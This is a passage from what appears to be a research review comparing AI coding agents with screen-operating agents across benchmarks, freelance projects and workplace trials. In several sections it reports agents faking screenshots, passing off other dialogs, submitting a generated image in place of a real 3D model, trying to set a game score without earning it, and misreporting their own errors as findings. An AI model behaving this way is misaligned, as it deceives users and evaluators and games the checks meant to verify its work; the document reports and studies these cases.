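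A common scale would remove some of this arbitrariness. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks from how different models perform on them, and gives each model a single score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee uses versions of the index for separate fields. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A computer-use version could show whether models that lead in coding also lead in computer use, and whether progress is faster in one than in the other. But as Nguyen and Fithian note, the index isn't tied to any outside measure such as human time, so equal scores in two fields would not mean that an agent could do equally long jobs in both.

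## Experiments that compare the screen with the command line

Several research groups have given agents the same tasks through different interfaces, which helps show whether coding and computer use are the same ability. On short tasks in common programs, a strong model now does about as well by writing code as by clicking. On long tasks, agents do worse with code alone than with the screen, and they do best with both.

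### Two jobs, by clicks and by script

Suppose a company wants to change the page size from Letter to A4 in 200 documents. An agent working through the screen opens each document, opens a menu, opens the page settings, picks A4, confirms, saves and closes the file. That is seven actions per document, or 1,400 in total. If the agent gets 99.9% of actions right and never corrects an error, it has about a one-in-four chance of finishing all 200 without a mistake.

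A coding agent can write a ten-line script that changes and saves every file in the folder, and a second script that lists any file that still has the wrong page size. But one mistake in the script can damage all 200 documents, and the agent may not notice that a table no longer fits on the narrower page.

Now suppose the job is to enter a claim in an old insurance program on another company's server. Staff use it through a remote desktop, which shows them a picture of the program and sends back their clicks and keystrokes. The agent can't reach the program's files or database, and there is no programming interface to call and no page code or accessibility tree to read. A script could still send keystrokes, but it couldn't tell whether a warning had appeared unless something read the picture. Most tasks that researchers have tested are more like the 200 documents than the insurance program.

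### Short tasks with freely written code

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a planning model assigns each part of a task to either a programmer model, which writes scripts, or an operator model, which uses the mouse and keyboard. The planner was OpenAI's o3, the programmer was OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, and the operator was a model OpenAI had trained for computer use. On OSWorld, the system completed 60.8% of tasks with both the programmer and the operator, 50.7% with only the operator, and 35.7% with only the programmer.

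Code did worst in everyday programs such as the browser and email, where the programmer alone completed 16% of tasks and the operator alone 59%. In office programs, the programmer completed 41% and the operator 44%, but the full system completed 65%. The two methods probably succeeded on different tasks, or on different parts of the same task.

Coding agents have improved a lot since then. In *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026), Bowen Wang put Codex and Claude Code inside each OSWorld environment and gave them the ordinary instructions, with no special method for controlling the screen. They scored about 50% under the official grading and about 70% after an audit.

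The grading scripts may explain the difference between those two figures. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, found that OSWorld's scripts sometimes miss a success that an agent reached through files or browser commands, because they check for the exact state that clicking would leave. They reran OSWorld with GPT-5.5, once through the screen and once through code. In both runs, an AI judge inspected the virtual machine to decide whether the user had got what they asked for, and people reviewed its verdicts.

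| Test on OSWorld | Model | Grading | Screen | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | o3 with helpers | official | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | official | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | audited | not given | 71.8% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | official | 78.0% | 49.9% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | audited | not given | 68.5% |
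| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | AI judge for both | 77.3% | 79.1% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the same judge graded both agents. Their scores differ by only six or seven tasks, too few to show that either method is better. But the coding agent made about half as many model calls, 14.3 per task compared with 29.0. It even completed more of the tasks in the image editor GIMP, 58% compared with 42%, though there were few GIMP tasks.

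Epoch AI had judged that code could do all or much of the work in about 45% of OSWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 completed far more than 45% of them without seeing the screen. A high OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at using a graphical interface.

### When agents can use only prepared commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) separated the two methods more strictly. For each of 440 tasks in 18 programs, every agent got the same instruction, starting state and final check. The screen agents could click and type but were not allowed to open a terminal. The command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, a set of prepared commands for each program, and were not allowed to edit files with their own code.

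| Model | Screen | Prepared commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, after repairs to the commands | not tested | 69.3% |

All three models that tried both methods did about twice as well through the screen, mainly because the commands were poor. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-5.5's failures and attributed 94% to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. One task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity. Every screen agent succeeded, and every command-line agent failed because the commands could not reliably create the labels.

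The screen also supplies details that a command-line agent has to guess. One task asked for a sphere labeled "Planet" in the design program FreeCAD. When a person adds a sphere through the menus, FreeCAD gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person then changes only the visible label. The command-line agent used "Planet" for both the label and the internal name, so it failed the check.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands. The original commands could produce only 37.6% of the results that the graders looked for. With the repaired set, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. The 69.3% is an upper limit, because the repairs were based on the graders' requirements. The repairs didn't help on browser tasks, where the score stayed at 35.3%, while GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of them through the screen.

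The screen agents failed for different reasons. Of 80 failures by GPT-5.4, 61% came from carrying out a sequence of operations wrongly or incompletely, and 39% from not finding the right control. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. All the command-line agents completed it, but the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages, labels or connecting lines still missing.

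When Zhou and colleagues added step-by-step directions to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. The agent's main difficulty was carrying out many screen actions without a mistake, rather than knowing which menus to use. This is why a short script has such an advantage on repetitive work.

### Longer tasks and combined interfaces

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on OSWorld 2.0 using Claude Opus 4.8. Its main agent works through code and calls a separate screen helper only when it finds no other way to do something.

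| Interface | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, from the original benchmark results | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Code first, with a screen helper | 26.9% | 61.6% |

The combined system cost about $7.80 per task, roughly a ninth of the cost of working from screenshots. It completed about seven more tasks, a difference that chance could partly explain. It also had other advantages over the command-line agent, including a separate check of the finished work, so the screen helper can't account for the whole difference between them.

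The main agent called the helper in only 28 of the 108 tasks. To test how much the helper's skill mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced Claude in that role with SFR-CUA, a much smaller model from Salesforce. On the original OSWorld, the partial score fell only slightly, from 81.9% to 81.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, it fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, below the score of the command-line agent without a helper.

That drop suggests that screen skill still matters on long tasks, but it is surprisingly large. If the 28 tasks had earned average credit, losing all of that credit would have lowered the score by only 16 points, but the score fell by 18. The agent may have called the weaker helper on more tasks, or something else may have differed between the runs.

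Most of the system's remaining errors had little to do with the interface. Yang and colleagues attributed 38 of its 79 imperfect tasks to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. Another 22 involved audio, video, real-time interaction or ambiguous instructions.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, giving them code, the accessibility tree and the screen together. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The paper compares this with a leaderboard entry of 31.4%, but the same model has scored higher in other tests, so the result doesn't show that the combined interface is better.

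They also removed one interface at a time from GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld. It scored 65.6% with all three interfaces, 66.1% without the screen, and 62.8% without the accessibility tree, which describes the buttons and menus in text. Removing the screen also added about 12% more steps. For ordinary programs, then, the text description can largely replace the screen. It wouldn't help with the insurance program, which doesn't provide one.

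Some work needs both interfaces. The 114 tasks in *WeaveBench* require an agent to see something on the screen and change something through code. For example, the agent might find a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edit the server's configuration file and check the dashboard again. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both interfaces, 3.5% with the command line alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. The results show that a model can have both skills and still have trouble combining them. Misreading the screen caused less than 4% of the three strongest models' failures. The results don't measure how common such work is, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that need both interfaces.

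### Does working around the screen count?

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, where agents could choose their methods, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code and other ways around the screen, while Claude Opus 4.7 put about 37% into those methods and 37% into the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 did well when a website had a clear structure behind it, but worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 was better at tracking things that existed only in the interface. Agents that kept switching between methods failed outright more often. These patterns come from one run per model. The weaker models also switched more, so switching may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

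Newer models also differ in which desktop interface they use. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its calls to the two interfaces, while GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80% of its calls.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that most agents avoid the graphical interface because they can't use it as people do. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it is developing a separate model for controlling the mouse and keyboard. In one of the examples it gives from OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It read the website's source code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent a reservation there directly. In another example, a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without earning it.

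Changing a game's score is more serious than skipping a hotel's booking page, because it doesn't do what the user asked. The hotel guest still gets a room, although the agent might miss a cancellation fee shown on the page. Real websites may also block requests that bypass the page, unlike the benchmark's self-hosted copies.

On OSWorld, XLANG Lab gives full credit for any valid method. For instance, if the agent must join two data files and the instructions don't specify how to treat their header rows, any reasonable way of joining them should pass. Li and colleagues are stricter when the task requires the graphical interface. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to reorder the sections of a document using a particular panel in LibreOffice Writer and provide screenshots. The judge gave it zero because it edited the file's code instead and passed off other dialog boxes as the panel.

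Agents often faked evidence. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the *WeaveBench* tasks when the judge examined only the finished work, but only 33.3% when the judge also examined how the agent had worked. All the agents had been told not to fake screenshots and could report that they were unable to take one. If a test checks only results, deception can therefore pass for a clever shortcut.

### One ability or two?

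One reading of these experiments is that coding ability will be enough for most computer work, and that the gap will close as agents learn to bypass the screen. If so, command-line agents should keep catching up with screen agents, better connections to programs should help more than better clicking, and the remaining failures should come mainly from reasoning. The evidence fits this reading well for short tasks in common software. GPT-5.5 did as well through code as through the screen on OSWorld, and repairing the prepared commands raised its score by 21 points without any change to the model.

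The other reading is Steelman Labs' view that agents have not really learned to use the interface. If so, they will do badly when they have only the screen, and larger models will not fix this. The company cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that test reaction time and mouse control. People complete over 95% of them, and the company reports that models are far behind. The unfinished diagrams in *GUI vs. CLI* also support this reading, as does the worse performance on OSWorld 2.0 with a weaker screen helper.

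But the strong form of the claim is hard to defend. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld, as listed by Yutori, using only a mouse and keyboard, and typed commands can't account for all of that score. Steelman Labs also argues that clicking would be cheaper than working around the interface, but clicking cost more with current models in tests by Li and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. A faster model made for clicking might change that, but Steelman Labs has published only a demonstration.

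The skills needed for operating a computer and for coding overlap a great deal. Both tasks depend on understanding the request, keeping track of details and checking the result, and on long tasks mistakes in these cause more failures than the interface does. Accurate clicking and quick reactions are separate skills, and coding practice doesn't obviously improve them.

How much that skill matters depends on how much software can be operated only through the screen, and these experiments provide little evidence of how much there is. Zhou and colleagues used only programs that had prepared commands, and removed tasks that one of the two methods could not reasonably do. OSWorld consists mostly of open-source programs whose files a script can read. An agent could do well on either test and still be unable to enter a claim in the old insurance program.

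## Real work and deployed agents

The best agents now meet about two-thirds of the requirements in some real office tasks, but clients and employers would reject most of their work. This evidence comes from tests based on work people are paid to do. The tests are scored on the finished product, and the agent can usually choose its method, so an agent that uses the screen well can still fail through poor judgment.

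### One organization's own tasks

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, started by trying to hand over his own job to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls this an underrated way to track AI's effect on work. The agents he tried in February failed every task.

In October, Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

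*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a colleague had submitted it.

Newer models had not changed this conclusion by 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although the two in the title have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

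The October failures that Hong and colleagues describe had little to do with operating a computer. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to be clear. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Part of the gap between coding and other jobs may therefore come from how clearly people can say what they want.

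Hong and colleagues warn that a model that meets 65% of the requirements isn't therefore 65% of the way to automating the work, because it may be meeting the easy ones. Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 have the same problem.

The trial also understates how much agents already do at Epoch AI. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organization now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks once models can do them, the best models could keep failing every remaining task while doing more and more of the organization's work.

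Fable 5.2 has done much better in a simulated workplace. ORGWorld put 18 models through nine-hour working days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 other models completed less than 20%. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly. One difference is that a simulation has to define success in advance, while an editor at Epoch AI can send back a chart because it looks cluttered.

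### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D modeling, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project.

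The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains how the index works. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

Many of the projects need specialist graphical software, so the index comes closer to measuring computer use than Epoch AI's trial does. The agents run inside Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for controlling the screen. They get a Linux desktop with more than 30 programs, such as Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video, and up to 24 hours per project. They can also do any amount of the work through the command line, and the results don't separate that from work done through the screen.

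| Agent | Automation rate, human judges | Automated judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not given |

The last three results date from July 2026. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%, based on the 218 projects it had been tested on before US export controls interrupted the test. The later figure is consistent with 38 successes in all 240 projects, so Fable 5 probably succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

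Some of the rise since 2025 comes from the software around the models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. All three models tested in July had this help, so it can't explain why Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, mainly to cover its higher price.

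Fable 5 may not be cheaper than a freelancer. If it spent its full budget on every project, each successful one would cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $600. The real cost is lower, because most projects finished within the budget. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in every six.

These results are close to what the rough horizon curves from the two OSWorld benchmarks would predict. For a task that takes a person 11.5 hours, the curves give success rates of 14% for Fable 5 and 6% for Opus 4.8. The agreement may be luck, because within the index, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer.

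The Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate a time horizon for the index because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Agents can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This mismatch is also a reason to distrust the 40-minute horizon estimated for computer use.

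### What the freelance projects reveal about screen skills

The Center for AI Safety shows three pieces of work by Fable 5, none of which a client would accept as finished. In one project, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier AI models' attempts, but the prongs around the stone were crude.

GPT-5.5 cheated on another project, which included realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

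An automated judge had trouble evaluating such work. The judge, itself an AI agent, opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the version from the agent being tested. The researchers set its passing threshold so that its results matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. It ranked the newer models in roughly the right order, but its estimates of their acceptance rates were more than twice the true rates.

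The Center for AI Safety concludes that judging the work requires operating professional programs competently, and that today's agents are still weakest at this. The fake bathroom supports that conclusion. But the threshold came from older, less polished work, so the judge might have missed newer failures even if it had used the programs well. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models.

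Newer models can keep control of a screen through a long session, at least in a game. In SpireClimb, a test by Epoch AI, models play the card-based strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty, whereas leading models six months earlier struggled to win at all. At the hardest setting it won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game waits for the player to move, so it doesn't test quick reactions.

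### Tests of professional work that say less about the screen

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare AI-made documents and other professional products with the work of people in the same field. An agent can produce many of these files with code, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that it can operate the software a professional would use. Human judges matter here too, because GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, according to an OpenAI finding cited by the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI left GDPval out of its main results for GPT-6 Astra and listed other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench and two sets of its own tasks.

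| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% | not listed | 35.8% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | not listed | 34.7% |

OpenAI lists AutomationBench separately from its computer-use tests, so the score doesn't measure how well a model operates a computer through the screen. OpenAI's score on it more than doubled from one model to the next, and Anthropic's nearly doubled. But GPT-6 Astra gained less than three points on OpenAI's design tasks.

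Specific training may explain part of this difference. OpenAI says that it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments" in addition to improving its computer use. If agents need such training for each kind of work, they will probably improve first at the jobs that developers choose and more slowly at others. Anthropic originally hoped that a model with a screen and a mouse could just apply what it already knew.

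The choice of jobs in a test also affects how much it can show about arbitrary tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited their benchmark to fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and law. When they released the benchmark on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This choice makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue, but it excludes much of the routine office work that people hope to give to computer-use agents.

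*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. So the best model across a range of professional work is not always the best at programming.

### How people use the two kinds of agent

Coding agents have become part of normal work at the companies that make them. In November, Linford (2026) noted in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. These companies have an interest in publicizing such figures, but bad code also harms them. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the programming it does, because people also decide what to build and check the results.

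Outside users report similar experiences. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) trying it on practical tasks. The newsletter concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer that could train other models, read logs, and deploy and debug whole systems.

Computer use has spread less. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote in September that it was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but that figure covers AI in general and may include people who use a chatbot every day but have never let it operate their computer.

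The products have also changed quickly. In early 2025, Furze predicted that within a year every major browser and operating system would offer an assistant like OpenAI's Operator. Many such assistants appeared, but people have not necessarily used them. Furze says he has yet to meet anyone who knows that Microsoft's version, Copilot in Edge, exists. OpenAI released a browser, Atlas, for its agent and retired the browser in 2026. The retirement shows that a separate browser was a poor way to offer the agent's features, but OpenAI had not given up on computer use, since it moved those features into its ChatGPT desktop app.

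Company rules and safeguards also slow adoption. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, business customers couldn't use it until an administrator enabled it. The model's safety checks can also interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while a task run through OpenAI's API stops. This is a minor nuisance for a programmer watching the screen, but it defeats the purpose of leaving an agent to work alone.

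Even good usage records could be hard to interpret, because people increasingly use coding agents for other work. Furze's main AI system is Claude Code, which runs on a small computer that holds all his files. If he asks it to reorganize his course materials, a count by product would record the job as coding. The same count could record software work as computer use when a programmer has an agent click through an app to test it. A fair comparison would have to count delegated jobs by type instead of by product.

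### What sellers and users report

OpenAI's leaders made some of the boldest claims about computer use around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Forlini described the accompanying video as seamless but staged. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a podcast trailer that the model felt fully human-level at operating a computer, according to the Chinese translation in 新智元's *奥特曼播客曝猛料*.

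Brockman's claim about speed is plausible. In OpenAI's own simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took less than half the time a skilled person needs. But a fast agent can still fail to finish a task or do it incorrectly.

Whether Altman's claim is true depends on which people he meant. Agents have outscored the students who set the human baseline on the original OSWorld, but they usually lose to the professionals in the Remote Labor Index, who know their software. Epoch AI's trial doesn't refute Altman, because he was talking about operating a computer and many of the faults in the trial were errors of reasoning. But both men were promoting a product, and neither offered a test that others could repeat.

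Furze sells courses on using AI, but he doesn't sell a model. Three days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, he published his verdict that computer use is mostly solved, drawing most of his examples from tasks that came up while he was writing the article. He also regularly uses Claude's browser extension to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do administrative work for his business. His continued choice to use the agent is better evidence than a single success. But he knows these sites well and can quickly spot and undo a mistake, which isn't true of arbitrary tasks.

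In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026), who runs a personal agent on Anthropic's models, found GPT-6 Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer". His opinion carries some weight because it went against his preferences, but he compared two competing products and didn't compare either with a person.

Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, gave the most heavily qualified praise. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether AI was now as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answered "almost". He excluded most jobs from the question because using a computer is only one part of them. He also wrote that the remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Epoch AI's overcrowded chart is a good example.

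### Demonstrations and benchmarks

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Astra on everyday jobs that, according to the company, included filling in Form 1040 (the main US income tax return), booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office and looking for an apartment.

A demonstration can show what a benchmark score leaves out, such as how long users would have to wait, whether the agent asks sensible questions and how it responds to correction. A demonstration can also use a live website that no researcher could copy for a test. Even one success proves that the task is possible, which is useful when no benchmark includes it.

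A demo video can't show how often the agent fails. If an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts at a task, someone who records five independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show. OpenAI states that its clips are edited excerpts and that the times it gives are for the runs shown, so those times may not be typical. Viewers can also miss errors, because a tax form with one wrong number looks much like a correct one.

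Benchmarks are better at revealing failures because researchers choose the tasks before they see the results and report every result. Careful judges can also find problems that a viewer would miss, as they did with the fake bathroom picture. But researchers have to decide in advance what counts as success, and they rarely measure how much work a person would need to repair a failed attempt.

People who use an agent repeatedly and check its results can provide some of that missing information. Epoch AI began automating its charting step after Fable 5.1 produced acceptable charts most of the time. Programmers have been gathering this kind of evidence about coding agents for longer.

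## Arguments and forecasts about how soon the gap closes

Language models learned to program before they learned to use other software, and the reasons affect how soon computer use might catch up. Better training could close the gap quickly if coding was just easier to train, but the gap could last if code has advantages that other work lacks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed computer use with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, in May 2025 (Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*). Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, and expected computer use to follow once labs put in enough effort. Patel wondered whether computer use was more like language modeling in 2007, when researchers had trained a simple model on two trillion pieces of text but useful chatbots were still many years away.

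### Practice material

Models can learn programming from vast amounts of public code, often accompanied by bug reports and fixes, but people rarely record themselves using a spreadsheet or a booking site. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave this shortage of recordings as one reason to expect slow progress. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared training agents on existing data to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980.

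The comparison is weaker than it seems because Mechanize was writing about software engineering. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a shortage of recorded work did not hold them back for long.

Developers can make up for missing recordings by having agents practice on simulated copies of programs that reset after each attempt. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes companies that build browser and Excel environments for this purpose. Patel took this as a bad sign, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

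Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a similar objection in February 2026 by saying that the practice tasks don't have to cover every skill (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. He expects the same to happen as practice tasks become more varied.

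There is good evidence that practice helps with common programs. Holo3, the small specialist model, came within a few points of Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld. Evidence that the skill carries over to other work is more mixed. After training for professional environments, GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on AutomationBench but hardly any on OpenAI's design tasks. A direct test of Amodei's view would compare how well a model does on programs it has practiced and on programs it has never seen.

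### Checking the work

Much of the recent progress in coding has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Code suits this method because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests, while nobody has a comparable test for a great essay. When Patel interviewed him, Douglas thought models trained this way had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics.

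Programming tests aren't perfect either. Douglas said models sometimes work out what a test expects and write that answer directly into the program. But the tests are still much more dependable than people's judgments of which of two answers is better, which tend to favor the longer one.

For other work, developers can use an AI model as an automatic judge. Such judges' verdicts mostly matched people's on the individual checkpoints of *OSWORLD 2.0*, but the judge for whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index scored newer models far too high. An agent trained against that judge could learn to submit more work like the fake bathroom picture. Automatic judges are therefore a good substitute for tests when a job breaks down into specific yes-or-no questions, but they are risky when quality depends on the work as a whole.

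Professionals' corrections can also become tests. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Accountants upload a client's documents, and Tax AI drafts the return. After the accountants correct and file the return, the system compares it with the draft field by field.

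A difference may not be an error, because an accountant might have carried a figure over from the previous year or might prefer another treatment. The team therefore reviews recurring differences and turns the real errors into automatic tests. Codex investigates the cause, changes Tax AI's software and runs the tests again. An engineer reviews the change before it goes into use.

At launch, Tax AI filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly on a quarter of returns, and within six weeks it did so on 86%. Getting 75% of the fields right is a low standard for a tax return, and the gains came from improving the software around the model, so they don't show that the model learned tax work. But the project shows that an office profession can produce the kind of automatic checks that programmers already had. Rental income alone, though, took about six weeks and a lot of engineers' time to reach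 90% on the team's measures of accuracy.

### Seeing the screen

A coding agent mostly reads text, which language models handle best. Patel argued that computer use would be harder because images take more computing power and models have had little training in clicking and dragging. Douglas thought the extra computing was manageable, and he considered the problem of locating objects in an image solved because models could already mark their positions.

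Douglas was mostly right about still images. GPT-6 Astra usually finds the right control in a screenshot, and general models no longer need the separate pointing model that helped o3 so much in 2025. Results on long tasks are less reassuring, since Claude Opus 4.7 still misread or missed things on the screen in nearly half its runs on *OSWORLD 2.0*.

An agent that works from screenshots misses whatever happens between them, which makes moving images a different problem. Steelman Labs argues that running the same screenshot loop ten times faster would only fill the model's memory sooner. The company instead wants a large model to plan the work while a separate, faster model controls the mouse.

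Douglas said most robotics companies already divide the work this way, partly because a robot has to adjust its movements many times a second. But he expects the division to disappear once a large model can spend less computation on easy actions. Computer use will benefit from every improvement in general models if he is right, but will need separate development and could stay behind for longer if Steelman Labs is right. The disagreement matters more for games, video and live calls than for ordinary office programs, which rarely require quick reactions.

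### Waiting for a result

A programmer's tests often finish in seconds, but Patel pointed out that an agent learning a two-hour computer task might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Bricken explained that this makes learning inefficient because a model gets feedback on every word when it learns to predict text, but in reinforcement learning it may get a single result at the end of a long attempt.

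Running many attempts at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. At the $72.40 per task that Claude Opus 4.8 cost on *OSWORLD 2.0* in June, 10,000 attempts would cost $724,000. At the $15.70 that Simular reported, they would cost $157,000. AI companies pay less than these prices to run their own models, but the figures suggest how much cheaper practice has become. Trainers can also give credit for each completed part of a task, as the benchmark's partial score does.

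Slow trials are becoming a problem for coding too. METR's longest software tasks take people many hours, so coding agents trained on such tasks would also have to wait for results. This disadvantage of computer use should shrink as coding agents take on longer tasks.

An agent can also write code that makes a slow task quick to check. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on US tax returns. In one version, the model received the taxpayer's details and worked out the return directly, with or without a web search. In another, it first translated the official forms and instructions into a program, which then calculated the returns. The table gives the share of returns correct under the strict scoring rule.

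| Model | Worked out directly | Directly, with web search | Program written in one pass | Program revised after running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0% | not listed | 62.5% | 95.0% |

Writing a program did not always help by itself. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with a web search than with a program it wrote in one pass. The large and consistent gains came when the models could run and fix their programs, as coding agents usually can. Judging by the percentages, the first two columns appear to cover about 50 returns and the last two about 40, so the comparison isn't exact, but this mismatch can't explain such large differences.

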